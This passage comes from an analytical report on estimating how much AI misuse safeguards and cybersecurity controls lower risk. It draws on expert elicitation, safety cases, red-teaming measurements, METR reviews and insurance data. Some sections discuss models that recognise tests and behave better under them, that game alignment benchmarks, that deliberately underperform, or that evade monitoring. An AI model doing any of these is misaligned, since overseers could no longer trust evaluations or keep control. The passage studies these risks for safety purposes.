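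The fraction displaced is probably the hardest of the four values to observe, because blocked attackers do not report what they did next. Estimates of AI uplift are one way to approach it. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) ran a two-hour pilot workshop about a single step, in which a criminal group that has broken into a large company creates and deploys malware. They told the experts that the group would succeed 25% of the time without AI. They then presented five tasks of increasing difficulty from Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, and asked for each task how likely the group would be to succeed with an AI model that could solve that task but nothing harder. The estimates were 30–35% with the models of the time, and 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest tasks. Only seven experts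 answered every question, and the researchers excluded two of the experts for misreading the question.

Suppose a safeguard cuts off all of the group's access to AI, and the group carries on without AI. With the weaker models, success falls from 30–35% to 25%, so the safeguard prevents 17–29% of the successes. With the stronger model, it prevents 38–62% of them. The fraction not displaced therefore grows as AI becomes more useful to attackers, and the 0.4 in the running example is near the bottom of the 38–62% range. But if the group can switch to an equally good model from someone else, the safeguard prevents none of the successes.

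### Layers that fail together

Developers often stack several safeguards so that an attack has to get past all of them. If two safeguards each fail 10% of the time, and their failures are independent, they fail together 1% of the time.

Safeguards on the same system are unlikely to be fully independent. Suppose two layers each fail 10% of the time, and a tenth of each layer's failures have a common cause, such as a way of disguising requests that gets past both the AI model and the filter that checks its answers. The common cause makes both layers fail 1% of the time. The other failures, at 9% for each layer, coincide about 0.8% of the time (0.09 × 0.09). Both layers therefore fail together about 1.8% of the time, nearly twice the 1% expected if all their failures were independent (0.1 × 0.1).

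Differences in attackers' skill have a similar effect, even if the layers share no flaw. Suppose each layer fails against 5% of ordinary attackers and 55% of experts, and a tenth of the attackers are experts. Each layer still fails 10% of the time on average. But an attacker who gets past the first layer is probably an expert, who has a good chance of getting past the second.

| Number of layers | All fail, if independent | All fail, with a common cause | All fail, with attackers of mixed skill |
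|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% | 3.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 1.7% |

If a common cause makes all the layers fail together 1% of the time, adding more layers cannot bring the failure rate below 1%. Removing that cause may reduce the risk more than adding another layer.

Displacement also limits how much adding layers helps. A second, independent layer in the running example would raise the fraction blocked from 80% to 96%, but the relative reduction would rise only from 14.4% to 17.3%.

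A common cause can distort the estimates themselves. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* relies on tests of what AI systems can do. If testers fail to bring out a system's full ability, or the system deliberately underperforms, every estimate that uses those tests will be too low. According to the paper, including this possibility in the models would probably matter more than any other parameter.

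### Nine models of cyberattacks

SaferAI, a group that works on AI risk management, has made the most developed attempt to put numbers on such paths for AI. In December 2025 it published *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, alongside the study by Murray and colleagues that applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack.

The method starts with combinations of attacker, target and type of attack. There are hundreds of these, so the researchers kept nine that were common, realistic and likely to change with AI. They range from an amateur who diverts a company's invoice payments to an elite government unit that steals missile designs. The model for each combination multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success.

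The researchers first estimated a baseline in which AI gives attackers no useful help. For the ransomware gangs described above, they started from about 700 groups that rent ransomware from its makers. They assumed that 200 of these were gangs of the right size, 80 of those attacked companies of the right size, 32 of those both stole and encrypted data, and about 10 of those got in through software flaws. They estimated that each gang makes 200 attempts a year. The number of gangs and the number of attempts per gang are both very uncertain, with ranges of 1 to 40 and 75 to 500. Multiplying the low ends gives 75 attempts a year, and multiplying the high ends gives 20,000.

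An expert reviewed each baseline. To test the review, the researchers sent one reviewer twelve probabilities, including three that they had falsified along with the reasons for them. The reviewer objected to all three. This is some evidence that a reviewer would catch a glaring error, though it comes from only one person.

To link the factors to AI, the researchers chose two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, as indicators of what an AI system can do. BountyBench is a set of real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. Experts then estimated each factor, assuming that a given task was the hardest the attackers' AI could solve. For the ransomware gangs, each expert made 50 estimates, covering ten factors at five levels of difficulty, and gave a range around each. The experts discussed their answers and then revised them. Murray and colleagues approached 43 experts, and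 nine took part.

The human experts covered only this scenario, but the researchers also had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five invented security specialists and make estimates for all nine. In the scenario both covered, the AI's probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often as much as 70% lower. Because these gaps multiply, the humans' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times the AI's. The results for the other eight scenarios may understate the risk because they rely only on the AI's estimates, which one human expert checked for implausible values.

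Finally, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and combines the values. Repeating this many times gives a distribution of expected annual losses. Taking all the values from the same expert preserves patterns such as general pessimism, which would partly average out if each repetition mixed values from different experts.

With the best AI of October 2025, expected losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios, and rose most for the amateur. They rose further with AI that could reliably solve all the benchmark tasks, which may now be the more relevant case. None of the four factors accounted for most of the increase across the scenarios.

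Expected losses fell in the other two, ransomware attacks on large companies and elite espionage. One reason is that the AI estimators thought the AI of the time would hinder skilled attackers. The other reason is partly a statistical artefact. For quantities, the method calculates an average as (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6. If the baseline runs from 1 to 40 with a most likely value of 10, the average is 13.5. If an estimator then narrows the range to between 5 and 15, the average falls to 10. The risk appears to drop by about a quarter, even though the most likely value is still 10.

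Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They also warn that their models, which estimate average losses, probably don't capture rare, enormous losses well. A company that wants to estimate the chance of a $500 million incident would need to model that extreme separately.

### From AI uplift to the effect of a safeguard

The nine models estimate how much risk AI adds, not how much a safety measure would remove. They assume attackers have unrestricted access to AI. They leave out new defences that victims might adopt in response, because the researchers expect attackers to take up AI faster than defenders. Murray and colleagues suggest that later versions could include, as a multiplier, the probability that an attacker gets past an AI model's safeguards. They left this factor out because determined attackers could still get past the safeguards.

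Restricting access can remove only the risk that AI adds, so the factor should apply to that part alone. Let R₀ be the risk without AI, R₁ the risk when every attacker has unrestricted access, and a the probability that an attacker gets access. Then:

risk = R₀ + a × (R₁ − R₀)

Suppose AI raises expected losses from $100 million to $150 million a year, and a safeguard cuts the probability of access from 100% to 20%. Expected losses fall to $110 million, a reduction of 27%. Multiplying the whole $150 million by 20% would overstate the reduction as 80%. AI accounts for a third of the losses, so if blocked attackers go back to working without AI, a third of the losses they would have caused are avoided and the rest are displaced.

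### How finely to split the path

The main argument for a detailed model is that narrow questions are easier to answer, because an expert who gives one broad probability has to weigh many things at once. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, separate questions also help show which steps drive the risk and where more research would reduce the uncertainty most.

Narrow questions can also reveal why experts disagree. In the malware pilot, Murray and colleagues split the experts into two groups. For an AI model that could solve the fourth of the five tasks, one group ended with estimates of 55% to 60%, and the other settled on 33%. The first group thought the model would greatly help criminals who lack technical skill. The second thought tidy exercises reveal little about the messy work of a real attack. A single question about total cyber risk would probably have hidden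 this disagreement.

But small errors compound. Suppose an attack has ten steps that each succeed 80% of the time, so the whole attack succeeds 11% of the time. If experts put every step at 90%, the estimate for the whole attack is 35%, more than three times too high. Errors in different directions partly cancel. If ten factors are each typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, and the errors are unrelated, the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 3.6. If all the errors go in the same direction, the product is wrong by a factor of about 58, and a single overall guess might well be more accurate.

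Detailed models can also miss routes to the harm, because they count only the routes that someone listed. An expert who estimates whether a government's hackers will get into a network can draw on a general sense of how often they succeed, even without knowing how they would get in. Engineers usually add a "leak" term to a model to cover unlisted routes, but *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* sets it to zero for simplicity.

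Overlooking routes to harm makes a safeguard look more effective than it is. Suppose the company in the running example overlooks routes that account for a quarter of the risk and puts the total at 1.5% a year instead of 2%. Its service accounts for half of the true risk but now appears to account for two-thirds, so the estimated relative reduction rises from 14.4% to 19.2%. The absolute reduction stays at 0.29 percentage points. A simple remedy is to estimate the total from past incidents and assign any risk the listed routes don't account for to a branch called "other".

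Wrongly treating factors as independent can bias the estimate in either direction. It exaggerates the benefit of layered safeguards, but it can leave out the benefit of deterrence. In the SaferAI models, the number of attackers does not depend on their chance of success. If a measure halves that chance and a fifth of the attackers then give up, the number of successful attacks falls by 60%, but the estimate from a model with a fixed number of attackers would be 50%.

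None of this shows whether splitting the path makes estimates more accurate. The researchers could compare human estimates with the AI's, but both could be wrong even if they agreed. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* proposes a better test, in which modellers publish predictions before an experiment on AI uplift and then compare them with the results.

Many errors in a risk estimate don't affect the estimated percentage by which a measure lowers the risk. If there are 40 ransomware gangs instead of an estimated 10, a measure that halves their chance of success still halves the risk. An error in a factor that the measure doesn't change scales the risk equally with and without the measure, so it cancels in the relative reduction but not in the absolute one. It therefore makes sense to model in detail the steps that the measure changes and the ways around them, and to use broad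 estimates elsewhere.

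## Using tests of a safeguard carried out before release

Estimates of how often a safeguard stops attackers usually come from tests before release. In these tests, called red teaming, developers pay people to try to defeat the safeguard and record how long it takes them. If the testers needed three days to get each answer the safeguard was meant to block, someone still has to estimate how many real attackers would spend that long, and how much harm the rest would do without the answers.

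*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for using tests of a safeguard before release to estimate how much it would lower risk. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system stays below a stated level. The example in the paper is for a hypothetical company that sells online access to an AI assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. A novice is someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. An attempt counts only if the novice works on it for more than two weeks.

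### From testers' effort to remaining risk

The company trains the assistant to refuse dangerous requests, filters requests and answers, checks customers' identities, bans repeat offenders and patches newly found weaknesses every 24 hours. To test these safeguards, experts write a set of harmful requests that represent the steps leading to the harm, and testers try to get the assistant to answer them. The company grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the assistant would be without safeguards). It then plots how many requests each tester has got fulfilled against the time they spent getting past the safeguards.

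Bans would keep interrupting the testers and make the results erratic, so the company leaves their accounts open and adds the time they would have lost to each ban. A second group of testers measures that time by trying to get past the identity checks. The company then combines the curves and extends them beyond the length of the test.

The next stage is what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model, which converts the time testers spent into expected harm. As an example with invented numbers, suppose novices make five attempts a year, each success causes $2 billion of damage, and people differ in how long they will keep trying.

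| Time the person will spend | Share of attempts | Success without the assistant | Success with it, no safeguards | Success with it, safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| 3 months | 30% | 1% | 10% | 2% |
| 9 months | 10% | 4% | 30% | 10% |
| Average attempt | | 0.7% | 7.2% | 1.6% |
| Expected damage per year | | $70 million | $720 million | $160 million |

The risk is $70 million a year before the company releases anything. Releasing the assistant with no safeguards would raise it to $720 million a year.

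The last column depends on the testers' results. Suppose a novice makes 20 requests in a month of work, and testers need three days to get past the safeguards for each one. That adds 60 days, so a month of useful work now takes three months. Someone prepared to spend nine months gets three months' worth of help, and their chance of success falls from 30% to 10%. Someone who will spend only one month gets ten days' worth, which is too little to succeed in this example. This model assumes that the safeguards don't change how long people are willing to spend.

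In symbols, let g(t) be the chance of success after time t without safeguards, and h(t) the chance with them. If a novice makes Q requests per unit of time, and getting past the safeguards for r requests takes E(r), then:

h(r/Q + E(r)) = g(r/Q)

The risk is a × D × ∫ h(t) f(t) dt, where a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage per success and f(t) describes how long people persist.

The model outputs the risk that the safeguarded assistant adds to the existing risk. Here that is $160 million minus $70 million, or $90 million a year. The company compares this with the limit it has set. If the limit is $100 million, it can release the assistant.

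The safeguards lower expected damage from $720 million to $160 million, a 78% reduction, if the company would have released the assistant without them. If it would have held the assistant back, expected damage without the safeguards is $70 million, and adding them raises it by $90 million because they make the release possible.

Applied literally, the equations can also overstate the benefit of a strong safeguard. Clymer and colleagues assume that novices make the same requests however long each one takes. If getting past the safeguards took years, the calculated chance of success would fall to zero, which would imply that releasing the assistant had made people less dangerous. Real people would carry on without the assistant, so the last column should never fall below the figures for success without it.

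### What the company measures and what experts judge

| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Attempts per year | Expert judgement |
| Damage per success | Expert judgement |
| How long people persist | Expert judgement |
| Chance of success without the assistant | Expert judgement |
| Chance of success with the assistant and no safeguards | Expert judgement, informed by tests of what the assistant can do |
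| Requests a novice makes per month | Expert judgement, informed by the same tests |
| Time needed to get past the safeguards | Measured by testers, then extrapolated; experts allow for illegal methods that testers cannot try |

Only the last input comes from testing the safeguards, and it has a large effect on the estimate. If testers needed a day and a half per request instead of three days, the assistant would add an estimated $200 million of harm a year instead of $90 million, assuming success rises linearly between the times in the example.

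But the judged inputs can also change the decision. Suppose the experts think that 20% of people, rather than 10%, would persist for nine months, and that 50% would stop after one month. With the same test results, the assistant now adds $150 million, and the company can't release it. The relative reduction from the safeguards falls only slightly, from 78% to 74%.

Clymer and colleagues describe the model as a toy with highly uncertain parameters, though they think it is better than no model. They choose cautious values to allow for the uncertainty, but warn that too much caution would "cry wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily. Cautious values can also distort estimates of how much the safeguards reduce risk. Overestimating what the assistant can do without safeguards makes the remaining risk look higher, which is the safer error when deciding whether to release. But it also makes the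 safeguards look more valuable, so comparisons between measures should use best estimates instead.

### From the test to ordinary use

The safety case covers only novices, so the testers need to be at least as good as novices at getting past safeguards. Clymer and colleagues would hire testers for their technical skill, pay them a bonus for success, and exclude anyone with shares in the company. Testers can also start with the easiest requests, which real attackers usually can't. These conditions should make the measured time an underestimate for a typical novice, but not necessarily for a government's hackers.

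Even good testers are few compared with the users of a released product. Suppose one person in 500 can find a general way past the safeguards. A team of 50 testers would have a 90% chance of missing it, but among 5,000 users who try, about ten would find it. If one of them shares the method, people who could never have found it themselves can use it. The model treats attempts as independent, so its estimate won't account for this sharing unless the company updates it.

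That is why Clymer and colleagues would keep testing after release, with testers who search the internet for new methods as attackers would. They also simulate the worst case, in which the safeguards suddenly stop working altogether. With their example values, the risk takes three months to pass the limit because attempts take time, so a company that reacts within one month would be quick enough. However, they assume in the simulation that news of the failure attracts no more attackers. They also leave open what to do about harms that need only a few requests or a few days.

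A safeguard only lowers risk when it is switched on. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has filters meant to stop its models helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters did not run on contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026. Even a perfectly accurate test of the filters could have missed this gap in coverage. The risk added by the gap depends more on who the contractors were than on the number of chats.

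Developers can check how well tests predict behaviour in use. *The perilous state of frontier AI* cites a June 2026 study in which OpenAI simulated the use of a model before release to predict its behaviour after release. The median error was a factor of 1.5, which is small compared with the uncertainty in most of the judged inputs above. But the method could not measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. On a service that handles 100 million messages a day, a behaviour just below that rate would occur nearly 500 times a day. This is a serious limitation for harms that need only one success.

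The method also assumes that the assistant behaves the same way whether or not it detects a test. If it refuses 95% of dangerous requests when it recognises a test but only 80% otherwise, four times as many will get through in use as the test suggests. Clymer and colleagues dismissed this concern for their example, partly because they thought AI models could not fake good behaviour reliably enough to survive safety testing. That argument has become harder to rely on. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that the company's models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that it is hard to tell whether training has only taught models to game the benchmarks that companies use to report on alignment. The problem is probably smaller for a separate filter than for the assistant's own refusals, since a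 filter is usually simpler and has a narrower job.

### Comparing a system with and without the safeguard

Evaluators can measure a safeguard's contribution directly by running the same requests with and without it. This matters most when there are several safeguards, because it is easy to attribute one safeguard's effect to another.

*Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) reports a study of AI assistants for biology in which researchers added their own controllers, programs that can block or edit answers, to models that already had safeguards from their provider. Two of the combinations, both using Claude Opus models, passed the study's main test of whether they blocked selectively. When the researchers separated the effects, the provider's own block accounted for 55.3 points of selectivity, and the two added controllers for −4.3 and 0.0 points. Someone who bought either controller because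 its combination passed would have gained no selectivity.

The researchers worked out this split after seeing the results, and it applies only to the controllers and settings they tried. It still shows why a test of a new safeguard needs a comparison group with all the existing safeguards in place. If the researchers had used a completely unprotected model for comparison, they would have attributed the provider's 55.3 points to the controllers.

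The same study also measured how often the safeguards obstructed legitimate users. On new tasks, the researchers could not rule out that the two systems obstructed as many as 51.8% and 40.9% of the harmless requests matched to dangerous ones. Their limit for such obstruction was 20%. A safeguard that blocked every request would stop all the dangerous ones, so the number of dangerous requests blocked is useful only alongside the number of harmless requests let through.

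Safeguards can also reduce safety by slowing down defenders who use AI. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models this trade-off for AI systems that anyone can download, where skilled users can remove the safeguards entirely. The safeguards may still deter opportunists who lack the skill or patience to remove them. If they prevent 30% of $100 million in opportunistic misuse, they save $30 million. If they also slow defensive work worth $200 million by a tenth, they cost $20 million, leaving a net benefit of $10 million. This result is theoretical, and the study did not measure the share of people who are deterred.

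Companies also gather evidence after release. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an October 2026 reply in which Dario Amodei, who leads Anthropic, wrote that the company had seen and blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for biological weapons. Blocked attempts are good evidence that some people try and that the safeguards sometimes work, but they don't show how many attempts went unnoticed or how many of the blocked ones would have led to harm.

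### When risk is low for some other reason

If evaluators conclude that a system with safeguards poses little risk, the reason may be that the system could not do much harm even without them, so this conclusion alone does not show that the safeguards work.

The clearest example concerns misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. In a report published in August 2026, Anthropic argues that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment is low. It bases this on three claims: the models probably have no strong hidden abilities, severe misalignment of an unknown kind is very unlikely, and the company's monitoring and other barriers would probably prevent a catastrophe in many of the remaining cases. For unknown misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, Anthropic claims only that its barriers are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

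METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, reviewed the argument and agreed that the risk was probably low as of July 2026 (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Its main reason was that the models had limited capabilities, not that the safeguards or training worked well. METR considered Anthropic's evidence far from adequate to rule out misalignment, and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version of the report, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

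A low risk can be weak evidence about safeguards, as this invented example shows. Each figure is the chance of a catastrophe in a year.

| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 0.1% | 20% |
| Safeguards that prevent half of catastrophes | 0.05% | 10% |
| Safeguards that prevent 95% | 0.005% | 1% |

With the weak model, the risk is low in every row, so a year without a catastrophe is almost no evidence about which row is correct. With the strong model, the best safeguards lower the risk by 19 percentage points, compared with about 0.1 for the weak model. But if the stronger model is better at evading its safeguards, safeguards that prevent 95% of catastrophes now might prevent only half of them later.

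A good safety record has the same limitation. In its March 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low, but its confidence rested partly on several weeks of public use without major incidents. That record is a sensible reason to think the total risk was low, but it doesn't show how much the safeguards reduced it.

It is also becoming harder to show that a model's capabilities are limited. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) already relied partly on limited capability. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that by February 2026, Anthropic's models had reached the top of most of the company's tests of autonomous work, so the company based its conclusion about their capabilities mainly on a survey of 16 staff. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest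 software tasks and could not put an upper limit on what the model could do. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

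Safety arguments may soon have to rely more on safeguards, so evaluators need evidence about safeguards that doesn't depend on the model being weak. They could instruct a model to attempt the same harmful actions in a contained setting with monitoring on and with it off, and compare how many it completes. They would need to repeat the test for each more capable model, and a model that misbehaves on instruction may hide its misbehaviour less skilfully than one with its own aims.

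## What computer security controls have achieved in practice

Computer security is a good place to learn what measures achieve against opponents who adapt, because companies have spent decades defending their computers against such opponents and insurers keep records of which companies suffered an attack. Published estimates for a single measure range from almost no reduction in risk to 99%, and much of the spread comes from differences in how researchers made the comparison.

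### What insurance claims show

Some of the most specific figures come from Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023). Marsh McLennan, a broker, sells cyber insurance and security advice, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. Its analysts matched organisations' questionnaire answers about which security controls (the field's name for measures) they used to US insurance claims and incident notices from November 2020 to November 2021. For each control, they divided the incident rate among organisations that said they did not use it by the rate among those that said they did.

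Automated hardening, in which software applies secure settings to a firm's machines and keeps them in place, had the highest ratio, with firms that used it nearly six times less likely to have an incident. The last two columns below are calculated from the published figures as if the control caused the whole difference, which is doubtful.

| Control | Firms that had it | Incident rate without it ÷ rate with it | Relative reduction | Fall in all incidents if every firm had it |
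|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated hardening | 96% | 5.58 | 82% | 15% |
| Central management of administrator rights | 35% | 2.92 | 66% | 56% |
| Advanced security software on each computer | 82% | 2.23 | 55% | 18% |
| Target of fixing high-severity flaws within a week | 24% | 2.19 | 54% | 47% |
| Phishing exercises at least once a year | 89% | 1.76 | 43% | 8% |

During the year, 9.6% of firms had an incident. For hardening, the ratio implies a rate of about 8% among firms that had it and 45% among those that didn't. Only one firm in 25 lacked hardening, so a few incidents more or fewer would change the 45% a lot. Extending hardening to so few firms would lower the overall rate only from 9.6% to 8.1%. Fixing flaws quickly has a much smaller ratio, but extending it to all firms would prevent three times as many incidents, because three-quarters of firms weren't doing it.

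The newer figures in Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) are smaller. Firms that regularly rehearsed their response to a breach were 13% less likely to have a material incident. Each extra 25% of workstations and laptops with endpoint detection, software that watches a machine for signs of attack, was associated with about a 10% lower likelihood of a breach. If the reductions compound, covering every machine instead of none would lower the likelihood by 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. Phishing-resistant versions of multi-factor login, which asks for a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone, were associated with a 9% lower likelihood of a breach than other versions.

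Two of these figures compare firms that use a control well with firms that use it less well, rather than firms with and without it. This is partly because few firms now lack the basics. According to Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025), the share of firms with endpoint detection rose from 82% to 91% in two years, and multi-factor login became nearly universal. If every firm has a control, having it can't explain why some firms are safer than others, even if the control works well.

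### Careful firms adopt everything

Firms that held response drills had fewer incidents, which is odd because drills mainly help after attackers have got in. Marsh suggests that rehearsals lead firms to improve their other defences. Alternatively, careful firms may be the ones that hold drills, and they would have had fewer incidents anyway. Statisticians call this confounding, where another factor affects both who adopts a measure and who comes to harm.

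Confounding can make a useless control look effective. Suppose half of all firms are careful and have a 5% chance of an incident each year, while the other half are careless and have a 15% chance. A new control does nothing, but 90% of the careful firms buy it and only 30% of the careless ones do. Three-quarters of the buyers are then careful, so 7.5% of buyers have an incident each year, compared with 13.75% of the other firms. The control appears to cut the risk by 45%, about as much as phishing exercises do in the table above.

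Marsh McLennan's 2023 figures contain a hint of this. Firms that aimed to fix "high" severity flaws within a week had a ratio of 2.19, while those that aimed to fix "critical" flaws within a week had a ratio of only 1.57, although critical flaws are more dangerous. Only a quarter of firms had the first target, compared with about half for the second, so the firms with the first target were probably the most diligent. Marsh McLennan considered each control separately and warned readers not to multiply the ratios, since firms tend to adopt controls together. Multiplying the five in the table would imply that a firm with none of the controls is 140 times as likely to have an incident as a firm with all of them.

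The peer-reviewed article *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2024) reviewed 18 field studies of security controls, including Marsh McLennan's. It cites a study of ransomware victims in which 69% of organisations with multi-factor login paid the ransom, compared with 81% without it. Multi-factor login doesn't help restore encrypted files, so the most likely explanation is that the organisations using it were better run in general.

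Few of the 18 studies could separate cause from correlation. Woods and Seymour still have some confidence in reducing the number of ways into a network (for example, by hardening) and fixing flaws quickly, the two controls that most consistently performed best. Several studies with different data agreed on them, and there is a clear technical reason why each should work. Commercial bias is a less likely explanation for these results because vendors can't easily sell either control as a product. Woods and Seymour are both affiliated with Coalition, a cyber insurer that produced one of the studies.

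### When protected firms look worse

Confounding can also hide a security measure's benefit. Banks invest heavily in security and still suffer many attacks, because criminals want what they have. *Digital Adoption and Cyber Security*, a study of Canadian businesses, put many controls into one statistical model and found that no single protective technology predicted which firms had incidents. Large firms were 5.7 percentage points more likely to have an incident than small firms.

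Firms also buy security in response to attacks. Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios*, matched 102 American organisations that disclosed ransomware attacks in 2019 or 2020 with 102 others of similar size in the same industries. In 2018, before the attacks, the attacked group had products covering an average of 1.54 of five basic security functions, and the other group 1.51. By 2022 the averages were 2.42 and 1.93. Someone who compared the groups only in 2022 might wrongly conclude that having more security products makes a ransomware attack more likely.

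Gandal, Moore and colleagues, in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, found the same pattern in a government survey of Israeli firms. Among the 993 firms they analysed, those with more controls reported more incidents. They tried to correct for this with an instrumental variable, which is something that affects a firm's incidents only by changing how many controls it has. Their variable was whether the firm had fully implemented a government security directive issued in 2017, at least a year and a half before the incidents.

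With this correction, the controls were estimated to lower the risk of an incident instead of raising it. For large firms with online sales and cloud services, which faced the most risk, adopting six basic controls lowered the estimated probability of an incident from 80% to 42%. The six included a strong password policy, up-to-date software and two-factor login. The estimated reduction is probably too large if firms that follow government directives are also careful in ways the survey didn't ask about. The survey also counted attempted attacks that a firm had to deal with, so 42% is not the chance of a successful break-in.

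### Multi-factor login, by account and by firm

The largest effect in this literature is for multi-factor login on individual accounts. In *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, Microsoft researchers Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023) studied commercial accounts on a Microsoft login service from April to September 2022. Specialists reviewed a sample of suspicious sessions to find out which accounts attackers had entered. The researchers then scaled up the results with a method epidemiologists use for under-reported events.

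Over five months, attackers compromised an estimated 1.0071% of accounts without multi-factor login and 0.0079% of accounts with it, a relative reduction of 99.2%. The absolute reduction was one percentage point, or one compromise prevented for every hundred accounts protected.

Nobody assigned accounts to multi-factor login at random, so confounding is possible here too. But it would have to be enormous to explain the result, because accounts without multi-factor login were 127 times as likely to be compromised. Even if the organisations that use it were so careful that their accounts would have had only a tenth of the usual risk without it, multi-factor login would still have cut that risk by 92%. The same assumption would more than account for the apparent effect of hardening, and an advantage of 9% for phishing-resistant login would disappear if the firms that chose it were already 9%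 safer.

The measured reductions are much smaller for whole organisations. In Marsh McLennan's 2023 data, firms that required multi-factor login for remote access, for administrators and for their most sensitive data had a ratio of 1.44, a relative reduction of 31%. The ratios for the separate questions about administrators and sensitive data were about 0.85, so firms that answered "yes" had slightly more incidents. Woods and Seymour suggest several reasons for the gap between 99% and 31%, including uneven roll-out, more capable attackers, and the weakness of comparing firms on one control at a time.

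Uneven roll-out could account for a lot of it, because an attacker may need only one account. If a firm has 1,000 accounts, each independently facing the risk that Meyer and colleagues estimated, attackers have a 7.6% chance of getting into at least one within five months when all the accounts have multi-factor login. If 50 accounts lack it, the chance is 44%, nearly six times as high, even though 95% of the accounts are covered. Attackers can also get in without logging in, for example through flaws in software.

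### A randomised trial of phishing training

Randomisation deals with confounding directly, because chance alone decides who gets the measure. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, reports an eight-month randomised trial in 2023 at UC San Diego Health, a large American hospital system. Each month, the researchers sent each of 19,789 employees one of ten fake phishing emails. Employees in four of the five groups saw a training page if they clicked the link, while those in the fifth saw only an error message.

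On average, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the untrained group. After adjusting for which email people received and for other differences, the researchers estimated that training reduced the odds of clicking by 9.5%. How recently someone had taken the hospital's compulsory annual security course made no detectable difference.

The choice of email affected click rates far more than the training did. In the untrained group, 31% clicked on a message about holiday policy and 1.6% on one about an Outlook password. A hospital that sent the holiday message before a training course and the password message afterwards could have reported a 95% drop in clicks even if the course had no effect. Some earlier studies that reported large benefits had no untrained group to rule this out.

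People completed only 24% of training sessions and, depending on the version, closed between 37% and 51% of the training pages immediately. In one earlier laboratory study, by contrast, volunteers had spent 15 minutes on the material. Studies may also overstate the benefit of training if they test people soon afterwards. *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, a 2026 paper on phishing campaigns, summarises an experiment in which mindfulness training made people less likely to fall for a fake email ten days later. Other studies that Ho and colleagues cite found that the benefits of security training fade within one to five months.

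More training might not help much. People who completed an interactive session were 19% less likely to fall for a later phishing email than those who left it unfinished, but they may have been more conscientious to start with. For static pages, each additional session that people completed was associated with an 18.5% higher likelihood of falling for a phishing email. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021), which reports an earlier experiment on more than 14,000 employees of one company, found that this kind of training didn't make people more resistant and could make them more susceptible.

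These trials make it hard to believe that phishing exercises cause 43% fewer incidents, as Marsh McLennan's ratio would imply if taken literally. Ho and colleagues cite an IBM estimate that phishing starts 16% of successful breaches. If that is roughly right, even an exercise that stopped every phishing attack would prevent only about 16% of breaches, so most of the 43% is probably due to other differences between the firms. The comparison isn't exact. The untrained employees in San Diego also received the fake emails, so that trial could not detect any benefit from the emails themselves.

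The trial also measured clicks, not breaches, and an attacker may need only one click to cause a breach. If training lowers the click rate from 14% to 12.3%, an attacker who emails 1,000 employees still gets 123 clicks, down from 140.

### Answers on a form

Most data on controls inside firms come from questionnaires, and firms have a reason to overstate their controls, since insurers may refuse to cover those without the standard ones. False answers usually make a control look less effective than it is. For example, if a control halves a 10% risk, but a fifth of the firms that claim to have it don't, the firms that claim to have it will have an incident rate of 6%, and the control will appear to reduce the risk by 40% instead of 50%.

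Partial deployment has a similar effect. Marsh McLennan converted graded answers to "yes" or "no", and a "yes" to one question about devices could mean anything from 75% to 100% of them. Even a firm with full coverage can leave a control in a weak setting. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025) reports that, in Marsh McLennan's later data, breaches were less likely where endpoint detection could block attacks. Better monitoring can also bias the comparison against a control, because a firm that watches its network closely will notice break-ins that other firms miss.

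### Attackers who adapt

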